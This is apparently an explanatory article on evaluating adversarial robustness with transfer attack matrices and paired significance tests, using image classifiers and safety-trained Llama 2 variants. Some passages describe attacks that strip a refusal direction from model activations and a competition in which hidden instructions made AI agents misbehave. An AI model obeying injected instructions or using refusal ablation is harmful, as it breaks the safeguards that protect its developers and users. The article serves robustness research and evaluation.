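# Comparing the adversarial robustness of model variants with transfer attack matrices and significance tests

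## What a transfer attack matrix records

A transfer attack matrix is a table of results from attacks on machine-learning models. Each row represents a model that researchers used to build attacks, each column represents a model they tried those attacks on, and each cell gives the share of attacks that worked. The matrix shows how well attacks carry over from one model to another. Researchers also use it for the narrower purpose of deciding whether one version of a model is more robust (harder to attack) than another.

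The attacks rely on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an adversarial example as a slightly altered copy of a correctly classified image that looks the same to a person but that the model gets wrong. Models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images altered with random noise, even when the noise is much larger. With language models the altered input is text, and an attack usually counts as successful if the model does something its developer meant to prevent.

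A defended model is one that its developers have changed to resist such attacks. A common defence is adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. Kurakin and colleagues trained the image classifier Inception v3 this way. This raised its accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9% under a simple one-step attack at the largest size they tested, and lowered its accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. The ordinary and the adversarially trained Inception v3 are two variants, meaning versions of a model that differ in defence, training recipe or training run.

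In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker has limited access or none. In a transfer attack, which is a black-box method, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a source model they can inspect and tries them on the target model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, call the source the "surrogate" and the target the "victim". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses the strictest version of this setting, in which each attack is built on a single source model and applied to the target unchanged, with no feedback from the target.

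### Why transfer results help to compare defences

Testing a defence by attacking it directly, with full access, can make the model look more robust than it is. Most of these white-box attacks follow the target's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Some defences hide or distort the gradient without removing the underlying errors, an effect known as gradient masking, and the attack then fails. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that much of the white-box progress reported up to then was illusory.

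Transferred attacks do not use the target's gradient, so masking does not affect them, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out. This makes them a useful check. An attacker who sees everything should do at least as well as one who sees nothing, so if transferred attacks beat the white-box attack, the white-box attack was too weak. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) applies this test to its own defence and reports a pass, because accuracy stayed higher under transferred attacks than under white-box ones. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) sets out the same check as a source-by-target table with the white-box cells underlined. (That table lists accuracy, so a high number there is good news for the target.)

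Many attackers cannot inspect the system they want to break. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats white-box tests as the worst case and black-box tests as closer to what may happen in practice.

### Why low transfer does not prove robustness

A target can resist transferred attacks because it is robust, or because the source was a poor guide to it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) separates these causes with a short calculation. Suppose the attacker may move an input by a distance of at most ε. Write g for the target's gradient at that input and ĝ for the source's. For small moves, the target's loss (the quantity that training tries to keep low) rises by roughly the product of the move and g. The attacker knows only ĝ, and so moves the full distance ε along ĝ. The rise in the target's loss is then

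ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ ≤ ε ‖g‖,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is the damage that a white-box attacker could do. Transfer damage is therefore white-box damage multiplied by cos θ, which measures how well the source's gradient lines up with the target's. A low value can come from a small ‖g‖, in which case the target really is less sensitive, or from a small cos θ, in which case the target may be wide open to an attacker with a better source. The formula concerns loss and small changes, so it does not predict success rates exactly, but the ambiguity carries over to them.

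Kurakin and colleagues trained four undefended image classifiers and attacked each with an iterative method, which refines the adversarial image over many steps. The attack caused errors on 99% to 100% of images when the source and target were the same model, but on only 27% to 35% when they were different. Someone who saw only the transfer results might have wrongly concluded that the four models were robust.

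The choice of sources can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the best attack from an undefended source degraded defended targets by 4.61%, while the best from a defended source degraded them by 17.19%. On this evidence, earlier evaluations that used only undefended sources severely underestimated the threat.

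### What the success rate is a share of

Each cell gives an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the target fails. Studies differ on which inputs they count, and the choice can change the ASR a lot.

Suppose the target classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and misclassifies 300 after it. It had already misclassified 90 of those 300, so the attack caused 210 new errors. (The attack also happened to correct 10 of the target's 100 original errors.) Suppose also that the attack fooled the source on 800 images, and that 200 of those are among the target's 210 new errors.

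| Measure | Inputs counted | Failures counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate under attack | All 1,000 images | 300 | 30.0% |
| ASR on initially correct images | The 900 that the target got right before the attack | 210 | 23.3% |
| Rate conditional on source success | The 800 on which the attack fooled the source | 200 | 25.0% |

All three describe the same attack on the same target. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial example, which gives an error rate under attack. This is simple, but it includes mistakes that the target would make without the attack. Such mistakes probably raise the figure for an adversarially trained model in their results. One basic iterative attack, built on a standard classifier called ResNet-50, scored 39.7% against that model and only 7.5% against an undefended vision transformer. Across all the gradient-based attacks they compared, weak and strong,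 the figure for the adversarially trained model stayed between 39.7% and 49.7%, while the figure for the transformer ran from 7.5% to 68.4%. Because the first figure changed so little with the strength of the attack, much of the 39.7% was probably there before the attack. The gap between the two models is therefore weak evidence that the defence made things worse.

Counting only inputs that the target got right before the attack avoids treating its existing errors as successful attacks. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, use this measure to compare detectors whose accuracy on clean images differs. *DecisionRobust* (2026) does the same for attacks on text, with a separate denominator of initially correct samples for each model.

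The rate conditional on source success measures how often an adversarial example that fools the attacker's own model also fools another model. Kurakin and colleagues reported this rate alongside the error rate over all images for the same models. From one copy of Inception v3 to the newer Inception v4, a one-step attack scored 47% conditional on source success and 45% over all images, while an iterative attack scored 9% and 27%. The one-step attack looks about five times as transferable as the iterative attack by the conditional rate, but less than twice as transferable by the overall rate. Most of the gap between the iterative attack's two rates probably comes from images that are hard for both models, since ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies more than a fifth of clean images.

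Definitions of the conditional rate vary. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, also counts only images that both models classified correctly before the attack. If the target above had initially been right on 740 of the 800 images, the rate would be 200/740, or 27.0%. He prefers this to a joint rate, which would divide the same 200 successes by all 1,000 images and give 20.0%. A joint rate falls whenever either model is less accurate or the attack does worse on the source, though neither has much to do with transfer.

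The ASR on initially correct inputs is usually the best starting point for comparing variants. However, each variant gets a slightly different set of inputs right, so the denominators differ. A variant that fails on hard images before the attack, for example, is never tested on them under attack. Keeping only the inputs that every model in the comparison got right solves this problem. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeated part of their analysis of 18 image classifiers this way in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*. Only 327 of their 1,000 images remained, but the trends held.

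### Reading the rows and columns

The matrix below is an invented example with three variants, P, Q and R. Each entry is an ASR in percent.

| Source | Target P | Target Q | Target R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 98 | 40 | 22 |
| **Q** | 30 | 95 | 18 |
| **R** | 52 | 44 | 70 |

The diagonal (98, 95, 70) holds white-box results, because the source and target are the same model. The other cells hold transfer results. For example, attacks built on P succeed against Q 40% of the time.

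Averaging down a column, without the diagonal, gives the target's mean transfer rate: 41% for P, 42% for Q and 20% for R. This average measures how vulnerable each target is to attacks from the other two models, so it is the one to use for comparing defences. Averaging along a row measures how strong each model is as a source of attacks: 31% for P, 24% for Q and 48% for R. R is therefore both the hardest of the three to attack and the best source. The two averages are easy to confuse, partly because their names vary. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* uses "mean transfer rate" for the row average because it investigates which models make good sources.

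Su and colleagues tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 classifiers. Attacks built on two VGG models transferred well to nearly all the others, which produced visible stripes in the matrix, while attacks from most other models worked mainly within their own family. Transfer also depended on direction for some pairs. Attacks built on VGG 16 worked very well against Inception-v2, but those built on Inception-v2 were much less effective against VGG.

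*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) draws on a public competition in which people hid instructions in material that AI agents would read. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. The 44 attacks that had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable, never worked on Opus.

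The diagonal of that matrix was also below 100%, although every attack had already worked once on its own source model. Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so some attacks failed when they were rerun. Each cell is therefore an estimate, even when the attack and the model are fixed.

A row also describes one particular trained model, not its design in general. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared sources that differed only in their initial random weights. Among the adversarial examples that fooled at least one target, the sources agreed on which ones would transfer in only 27% of cases, or 14% when the attack had to produce a specific wrong answer. Average rates can vary less between training runs. Kurakin and colleagues' two copies of Inception v3, trained from different random starts, had one-step conditional rates of 47% and 51% against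 Inception v4.

### Comparing two targets on the same sources

Leaving out the diagonal makes sense when the question is about transfer, but each model's mean then covers a different set of sources, so comparing the means can mislead. In the example, P's mean transfer rate is 41%, from attacks built on Q and R, and Q's is 42%, from attacks built on P and R. P looks slightly more robust by these means, but Q is more robust against attacks from R, the only source they share. Those attacks succeed 52% of the time against P and 44% against Q.

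The arithmetic shows where the reversal comes from. With n models in the matrix, the difference between the two column means is

mean(P) − mean(Q) = [ S + (ASR from Q to P − ASR from P to Q) ] / (n − 1),

where S adds up the differences between P and Q over every source they share. In the example, S is 52 − 44 = 8 and the remaining term is 30 − 40 = −10, so the difference is −2/2 = −1 point. The remaining term mixes up two things: how vulnerable each model is as a target and how strong the other one is as a source. Here P is the stronger source (its row mean is 31, against 24 for Q), so Q faced the harder opponent.

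Under the common-source rule, two targets should therefore be compared only on sources other than themselves. The problem is smaller in larger matrices, because any two targets in a matrix of sixty models share 58 of their 59 sources, but a single extreme row can still matter. In the competition matrix, Claude Sonnet 4.5's column includes the attacks that broke Opus, which succeeded against Sonnet at least 44% of the time. Sonnet's average covers twelve sources, so these attacks add at least 3.7 points to it. Opus's average excludes them because they are on the diagonal for Opus.

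The same reasoning applies to other gaps in a table. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tests how well defences developed on some language models work on others, but not every target received every defence. Its comparison of candidate defences includes only the 15 targets that received all of them, so every figure is calculated from the same models.

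### Telling a difference from chance

Even when two variants are compared on the same sources and inputs, some differences between them will be due to chance in the sample. Statistical tests start from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no real difference between the two variants. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value, conventionally below 0.05, counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. The p-value does not measure the probability that the null hypothesis is true or the size of the difference.

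*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* tests whether models that fit their training data loosely make better sources than models that fit it closely. It repeats the experiment ten times with different splits of the data and counts how often the looser model was the better source. If the two kinds were equally good, each repetition would be like a coin toss, and a ten-to-nothing result in either direction would have a probability of 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A result at least as lopsided as nine to one, in either direction, would have a probability of about 0.02.

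A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a quantity. If the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. For the earlier ASR of 210 out of 900, the standard calculation gives an interval from about 20.6% to 26.1%. Kurakin and colleagues had 50,000 test images, so their intervals were much narrower, and they used them to mark defences that were statistically tied for best.

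The interval just calculated describes how the result might vary with a fresh sample of images, given the same source, target and attack. It does not cover a new training run or a different source, and more images would not help with either. In the three-model example, ten thousand images could establish beyond much doubt that Q resists attacks from R better than P does, but they would not show how the two compare under attacks from a fourth model. An analyst cannot solve this by treating every cell as a separate piece of evidence, because cells that share a model are not independent. Anyone who runs many tests should also expect some false positives, about one in every twenty tests at the 0.05 level when there are no real differences.

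## Three safety-trained variants of Llama 2: testing differences on the same prompts

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) compares three variants of Llama 2 7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. The standard variant is Meta's chat version, which learned from examples to refuse harmful requests (supervised safety fine-tuning). The other two add adversarial training to it. In the embedding-trained variant, this training disturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's words at the model's input. In the latent-trained variant, it disturbs the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text, at the fourth of 32 layers. Each variant has only one trained model.

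The attack estimates a direction in a model's activations that is associated with refusal, and removes it while the model answers. Abbas and colleagues computed this direction from one variant and used it to attack the same variant or another, so their results fit into a transfer attack matrix. They tested each combination on the same 520 harmful requests, 420 from the public AdvBench collection and 100 from GPT-4.

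The matrix below gives the share of requests that the target still refused, followed by the implied count. These are refusal rates, not ASRs, so a higher number means a more robust target.

| Attack computed from | Target: standard | Target: embedding-trained | Target: latent-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 20.38% (106) | 24.04% (125) | 25.77% (134) |
| **Embedding-trained** | not run | 38.08% (198) | not run |
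| **Latent-trained** | 10.77% (56) | 13.65% (71) | 16.92% (88) |

Two cells are empty because Abbas and colleagues never tried the embedding-derived attack on the other variants. They write in their discussion that the latent-trained variant resists attacks derived from both of the others, but their results support this only for attacks derived from the standard variant. In a matrix of three models, the common-source rule leaves one source for each pair of targets. For the standard and latent-trained variants, that source is the embedding-trained variant, so without the missing results these two can't be compared under the rule.

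### Own attacks and borrowed attacks

On the diagonal, the embedding-trained variant refused 38.08% of requests (95% interval 33.91% to 42.25%), the standard variant 20.38% (16.91% to 23.85%) and the latent-trained variant 16.92% (13.71% to 20.13%). On these figures, latent adversarial training made the model slightly worse than no adversarial training.

The rest of the matrix suggests the opposite. The latent-trained variant refused 25.77% of requests under the attack transferred from the standard variant, compared with 16.92% under its own. In both complete rows, where all three targets faced the same attack, the latent-trained variant refused the most and the standard variant the least.

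Abbas and colleagues explain this by how the variants represent refusal. They took the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests and found that the top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the latent-trained variant, against about 54% in the standard variant and 49% in the embedding-trained one. If refusal is more concentrated, a single direction captures more of it, and removing that direction weakens refusal more. The latent-trained variant would then be a strong source of attacks as well as a fairly resistant target, and its diagonal entry would make it look less resistant because it is attacked there with its own direction.

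The same problem makes the embedding-trained variant look more robust than it is. Its refusal rate was 38.08% under its own white-box attack, but only 24.04% and 13.65% under the two transferred attacks, so the 38.08% mostly reflects a weak attack. The standard variant's diagonal result is inflated in the same way, with a refusal rate of 20.38% under its own attack and 10.77% under the latent-derived one.

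The diagonal shows how each variant fares against the direction computed from its own activations, while a row shows how the variants compare against one fixed direction. The row comparison is the better guide to robustness in this study, because an attacker needs access to the target's activations in either case and can use whichever direction works best. Of the directions tried, the latent-derived one worked best on every target.

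### Testing the published rates

Abbas and colleagues write that, under own attacks, the latent-trained variant performed "notably worse" than the standard one. The counts are 88 and 106 refusals out of 520. The usual test for two rates from separate samples is the two-proportion test. It first pools the samples to get a common rate, p̂ = (106 + 88)/1,040 = 18.65%, and then divides the observed gap by its standard error, the typical size of a chance gap:

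z = (0.2038 − 0.1692) / √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/520 + 1/520) ] = 0.0346 / 0.0242 = 1.43.

A z of 1.96 or more in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Here p is 0.15, so the published rates do not establish that the latent-trained variant is worse than the standard one, or that the two are equal. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.3 points in favour of the latent-trained variant to 8.2 points against it. The embedding-trained variant's lead is much larger than chance would plausibly explain, with z = 6.3 against the standard variant and 7.6 against the latent-trained one.

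*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a version of this test that needs only published standard errors. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the standard and latent-trained variants, the standard errors are 1.77 and 1.64 points, which combine to 2.41, and z is again 1.43. This test is better than checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap, which is too strict. Here, the intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of about 6.7 points, but a gap of 4.7 points would already be significant.

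### McNemar's test

The standard and latent-trained variants received the same 520 requests, but the two-proportion test treats the data as if each variant had received a different set. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, and this affects both variants alike. A paired test removes this shared variation by comparing the variants request by request. McNemar's test is a paired test for outcomes with two possible values, such as refused and not refused.

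Each request falls into one of four groups: both variants refused it, neither did, only the standard variant did, or only the latent-trained variant did. The test uses only the requests on which the variants differed, called discordant cases, because the others do not favour either variant. Let b be the number of requests that only the standard variant refused and c the number that only the latent-trained variant refused, so there are b + c discordant cases.

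If the two variants are equally likely to refuse, a discordant request is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The count b then has an expected value of (b + c)/2 and a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. Measuring how far b lies from its expected value, in standard deviations, gives

z = [ b − (b + c)/2 ] / [ √(b + c)/2 ] = (b − c)/√(b + c).

Squaring this gives the usual form of the statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), which must exceed 3.84 (1.96 squared) for a p-value below 0.05.

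The published counts determine the numerator of this formula. If a is the number of requests both variants refused, then a + b = 106 and a + c = 88, so b − c = 18 for any a. The statistic is therefore 324/(b + c), which exceeds 3.84 only if at most 84 requests are discordant. The number of discordant requests can't be calculated from the paper's rates. It could be as low as 18, if the standard variant refused everything the latent-trained one refused, or as high as 194, if they never refused the same request.

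| Discordant requests (b + c) | b | c | Correlation between outcomes | 324/(b + c) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.89 | 18.00 | 0.00002 |
| 48 | 33 | 15 | 0.70 | 6.75 | 0.009 |
| 84 | 51 | 33 | 0.47 | 3.86 | 0.0495 |
| 110 | 64 | 46 | 0.31 | 2.95 | 0.09 |
| 158 | 88 | 70 | 0.00 | 2.05 | 0.15 |
| 194 | 106 | 88 | −0.23 | 1.67 | 0.20 |

All six rows are consistent with the published refusal rates. The row with zero correlation gives the same p-value as the two-proportion test, because pairing doesn't help when a request's outcome on one variant doesn't predict its outcome on the other.

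Other evaluations suggest roughly how many requests are discordant, but not precisely enough to show whether the true number is above or below the cut-off of 84. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading language models on popular tests. A correlation of 0.3 would imply about 111 discordant requests, and 0.7 would imply about 48. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is often close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's score. This rule implies between 74 and 85 discordant requests, depending on which variant's rate is used as p, a range that also includes the cut-off.

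Both guides may be unsuitable here. Variants of one base model could agree more often than unrelated models do, but each variant faced a different attack, which could make them agree less. The benefit of pairing also varies a lot between experiments. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that pairing reduced the standard error of a change in accuracy by about 40% when the images had digital corruptions, but by less than 10% in an extreme condition where results on the altered images hardly varied. For the gap between the standard and latent-trained variants to become significant, pairing would need to reduce its standard error by about 27%.

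### Gaps that are significant whatever the overlap

For larger gaps, the published refusal counts can be enough to establish significance. The number of discordant requests cannot exceed the sum of the two counts, so McNemar's statistic is at least the squared gap divided by that sum. If this lower bound exceeds 3.84, the difference is significant at the 5% level however the refusals overlap.

The latent-trained variant refused significantly more requests under the standard-derived attack (134) than under its own (88). The statistic is at least 46²/222 = 9.5, so the p-value is at most 0.002. This test pairs two attacks on one target, but the arithmetic is the same. The latent-derived attack also did better than every other attack tried on the standard and embedding-trained variants, with a statistic of at least 14.9 each time. The evidence that the latent-trained variant is the strongest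 source of attacks is therefore solid, apart from the two missing cells.

The evidence about targets is weaker. Under the attack derived from the latent-trained variant, that variant refused 88 requests and the standard variant refused 56, which gives a test statistic of at least 7.1 and a p-value of at most 0.008. This comparison breaks the common-source rule because the attack's source is also one of the targets. That should put the latent-trained variant at a disadvantage, but it still refused more requests. The result therefore favours latent adversarial training over standard fine-tuning, the opposite of what the diagonal suggests.

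Two comparisons in the matrix follow the common-source rule, but the published rates are not enough to establish a difference in either. Under the standard-derived attack, the latent-trained variant refused 134 requests and the embedding-trained one refused 125 (p = 0.52 by the two-proportion test). Under the latent-derived attack, the embedding-trained variant refused 71 and the standard one refused 56 (p = 0.16). A paired test could still find either difference significant, but only if there were at most 21 discordant requests (those that one variant refused and the other did not) in the first comparison, or at most 57 in the second. The p-values above are not adjusted for the number of comparisons made.

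### Small numbers of discordant requests

The cut-off of 3.84 relies on an approximation that becomes poor when b + c is small. A common rule is to switch to the binomial distribution, which describes coin tosses exactly, when there are fewer than 20 or 25 discordant cases. The exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), with i running from 0 to the smaller of b and c,

where C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of b + c. (If b = c, the p-value is 1.) With five discordant requests, even a five-to-nothing split gives p = 2/32 = 0.06, so the exact test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level with fewer than six.

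Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, warn that the exact test is too cautious. In one of their examples, which compares 161 cancer patients before and after a treatment, 16 discordant cases went in one direction and 6 in the other. The approximate test gives p = 0.033 and the exact test gives 0.053. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.035 here. Across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no real difference, the false positive rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test, 3.5% for the mid-p test and 4.3% for the approximate test, against a target of 5%. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, while the approximate test's did in 29% of scenarios, reaching at most 5.4%.

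Which version of the test is used would matter for the standard and latent-trained variants if the true number of discordant requests were near the cut-off. The limit of 84 drops to 82 with the mid-p test and to 74 with the exact test. An analyst should choose the version before seeing the results.

### Publishing the outcome of every prompt

Abbas and colleagues must have had the missing number, since they needed the outcome of each request to calculate the rates. A small file, with one row for each of the 520 requests and one column for each of the seven cells of the matrix, would let any reader run every paired test above. Where a full file is impractical, the two discordant counts for each pair of targets are enough for McNemar's test. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which compares the safety of language models on shared prompts, uses half of a square table to report these counts for every pair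 of models.

In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) used a paired design to test language models that send each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks. They wanted to know whether using fewer subnetworks to save time weakens refusal. They gave the original and modified versions of each model the same 472 harmful requests, with the same added text discouraging refusal. They counted the responses that changed from safe to harmful and from harmful to safe, applied the exact McNemar test, and reported intervals designed for paired differences. In one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the share of harmful responses rose from 46.6% to 65.0%.

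They also ran the original models again with the requests in a different order. Some responses changed because computations on graphics chips are not perfectly repeatable, and the net change reached 2.75 percentage points. The gap between the standard and latent-trained variants under their own attacks is not much larger, at 3.5 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and set-ups, but it suggests that running each request only once leaves some doubt about a gap of this size. Errors in judging what counts as a refusal also leave some doubt.

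Repeated runs can reduce this noise. Wang found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test and 8 points in a paired one. Pairing and averaging over many answers per question lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. McNemar's test does not apply to these averages because they are not yes-or-no outcomes, but Miller's paired method does. It takes the difference between the two models' averages on each question, then calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of questions. Repeated answers do not count as extra questions because they are not independent of each other.

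Closely related prompts cause a similar problem. If a test set contains several versions of the same request, their outcomes tend to be correlated, so the set provides less information than the same number of unrelated prompts would. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage. Treating each group of related prompts as the unit of replication corrects for this.

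More prompts would also help. If the true gap between the standard and latent-trained variants under their own attacks is the observed 3.5 points, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 2,000 prompts per variant for an unpaired test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A paired test would need about 1,000 if Wang's rule of thumb holds, roughly twice as many as Abbas and colleagues used.

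## Image classifiers attacked from defended and undefended sources: what the average is taken over

The comparisons of Llama 2 variants used one source at a time. Studies of image classifiers usually average over many sources, so which variant looks more robust can depend on how many of those sources are defended.

### The 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest between attacks and defences that Google Brain ran in 2017 at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Teams submitted their methods as programs. The final round had 107 defences, 91 attacks that aimed to cause any error, and 65 targeted attacks, which aimed for a specific wrong label. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, then ran every defence on every set of altered images. Attackers could not inspect or query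 the defences, so the results formed a large transfer attack matrix. Each row represented an attack program together with the source models its team had chosen, rather than a single source model.

A defence's score was its accuracy averaged over attacks and images:

score(d) = (1 / (|A| N)) × Σₐ Σₖ [d labels image k correctly after attack a],

where |A| is the number of attacks, N is the number of images, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. An attack's score was the error rate it caused, averaged over defences in the same way. Attacks that failed to process some of the images did not count towards the defences' scores. The published totals imply that 145 attacks did count.

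After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's worst score, meaning its accuracy against whichever attack hurt it most.

| Defence | Rank by average | Average accuracy | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

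One attack fooled the winning defence on 88% of images but lowered its average by only about 0.6 points, because the average covered 145 attacks. More than a third of these were probably targeted attacks, which the organisers describe as much weaker, so including them probably raised every defence's average. The defence ranked 24th had the best worst score.

The worst score has a different weakness, which is that it rests on a single row. The organisers' best baseline was an adversarially trained model, and the team with the winning attack appears to have used the same model as one of its sources. The baseline's 1.9% may therefore be close to a white-box result, which the teams' private defences did not have to face. A worst score can also only fall as the pool of attacks grows. (It still assumes one attack for all images, unlike a multi-source oracle, which counts an image as broken if any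 attack in the pool breaks it.)

### What has changed since

Many of these comparisons now appear on public leaderboards. RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box attacks, and offers the models for download. *BlackboxBench* (2023) provides a leaderboard of black-box attacks.

RobustBench also sets a standard attack budget, the largest change an attack may make to any colour value in the image, where values run from 0 to 255. The budget is 4/255 for ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten categories. The 2017 competition used budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and many transfer studies still use 16/255.

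Defended models are now easy to download, so attackers can use them as sources. The winning attack in 2017 combined eight source models, four of them adversarially trained. Many later evaluations still used only undefended sources, and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* cites nine such evaluations.

In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticise this habit in research on attacks that combine several sources and then refine the result by querying the target. They argue that earlier tests were biased because they ignored the effect of source choice and avoided robust targets. Their conference slides list eight such attacks, each tested with between 3 and 20 sources. An attack tested with 20 sources may look better than one tested with 3 only because of its sources. Their benchmark therefore runs all the attacks in the same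 17 settings, which include similar and dissimilar source architectures and robust targets. The existing attacks did not generalise to the harder settings, and querying the target helped little or not at all.

Their results are about attacks, but a defence's column average depends on the source pool in the same way. Wang and colleagues complain more generally that the field has no standard framework for evaluating transfer attacks, which may bias its results.

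### Matching the source to the target

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Nine were transfer attacks, and the other four queried the target. The targets included nine defended models from RobustBench (the abstract counts eight defences).

Their first experiment used only undefended sources. Eleven of the 13 attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50, but none reached 17% against an adversarially trained one. They then compared undefended sources with defended ones, using the same architecture for both wherever an attack needed only one source. The undefended sources did better by an average of 35.2 percentage points against an undefended target, while the defended sources did better by 6.4 points against four defended targets. Switching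 one transfer attack from an undefended source to a defended one raised its success rate from 0.5% to 8.2% against the most robust target, but cut it from 49.4% to 18.0% against the undefended target.

Gradient measurements support this pattern. Over 1,000 images, the gradients of defended targets aligned better with those of defended sources than with those of undefended sources, even across different architectures. Better alignment means a higher cos θ in the transfer damage formula given earlier.

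Undefended sources can also change the ranking among defended targets. One of the nine models, an ensemble of a defended classifier and an ordinary one, came second under AutoAttack but did worse against seven of the black-box attacks than models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that attacks from undefended sources exploit the ordinary half of the ensemble. A pool of only undefended sources would penalise this design in particular.

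Their results also include two adversarially trained models, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. AutoAttack succeeded on 50.5% of images against ResNet-18 and 43.8% against ResNet-50, so ResNet-18 is weaker. Yet all ten transfer attacks succeeded less often against ResNet-18. Their success rates were only 0.9% to 2.9%, and most of the attacks came from a single undefended source, a wider version of ResNet-50. That source may simply resemble ResNet-50 more than ResNet-18. The ten results are not independent, because they share the same images and mostly the same source.

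*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ran nine attacks in its main experiment against 78 CIFAR-10 models, 66 of them defended, and 85 ImageNet models, 17 of them defended. The sources were either undefended models or one of three defended models: the least robust, the median and the most robust by white-box accuracy. The table gives the percentage-point rise in error rate, averaged over the nine attacks.

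| Source | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Least robust defended | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Median defended | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Most robust defended | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

The pattern matches *RobustBlack* in that each kind of source, defended or undefended, works best against targets of the same kind. The comparison may slightly favour the undefended sources, because each attack used undefended sources from its original paper where possible, while all nine shared three defended sources.

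Both studies also found that one attack, LGV, was an exception. Against undefended targets, it did nearly as well from defended sources as from undefended ones. LGV continues to train its source before building the attack, and both studies suggest that this extra training wears away the source's defence. A source labelled as defended may therefore no longer be defended by the time LGV builds the attack.

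The median defended source did better than the most robust one against defended CIFAR-10 models, and slightly worse on ImageNet. A follow-up experiment ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness, picked one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of the ten to attack all the other defended models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a source's robustness and its success as a source ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. The paper concludes that the source's robustness is not a significant factor.

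Ten sources are too few to support a firm conclusion, because the data are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. With ten points, a correlation must exceed 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Adding images does not help, because the unit of replication is the source.

### Where the studies conflict

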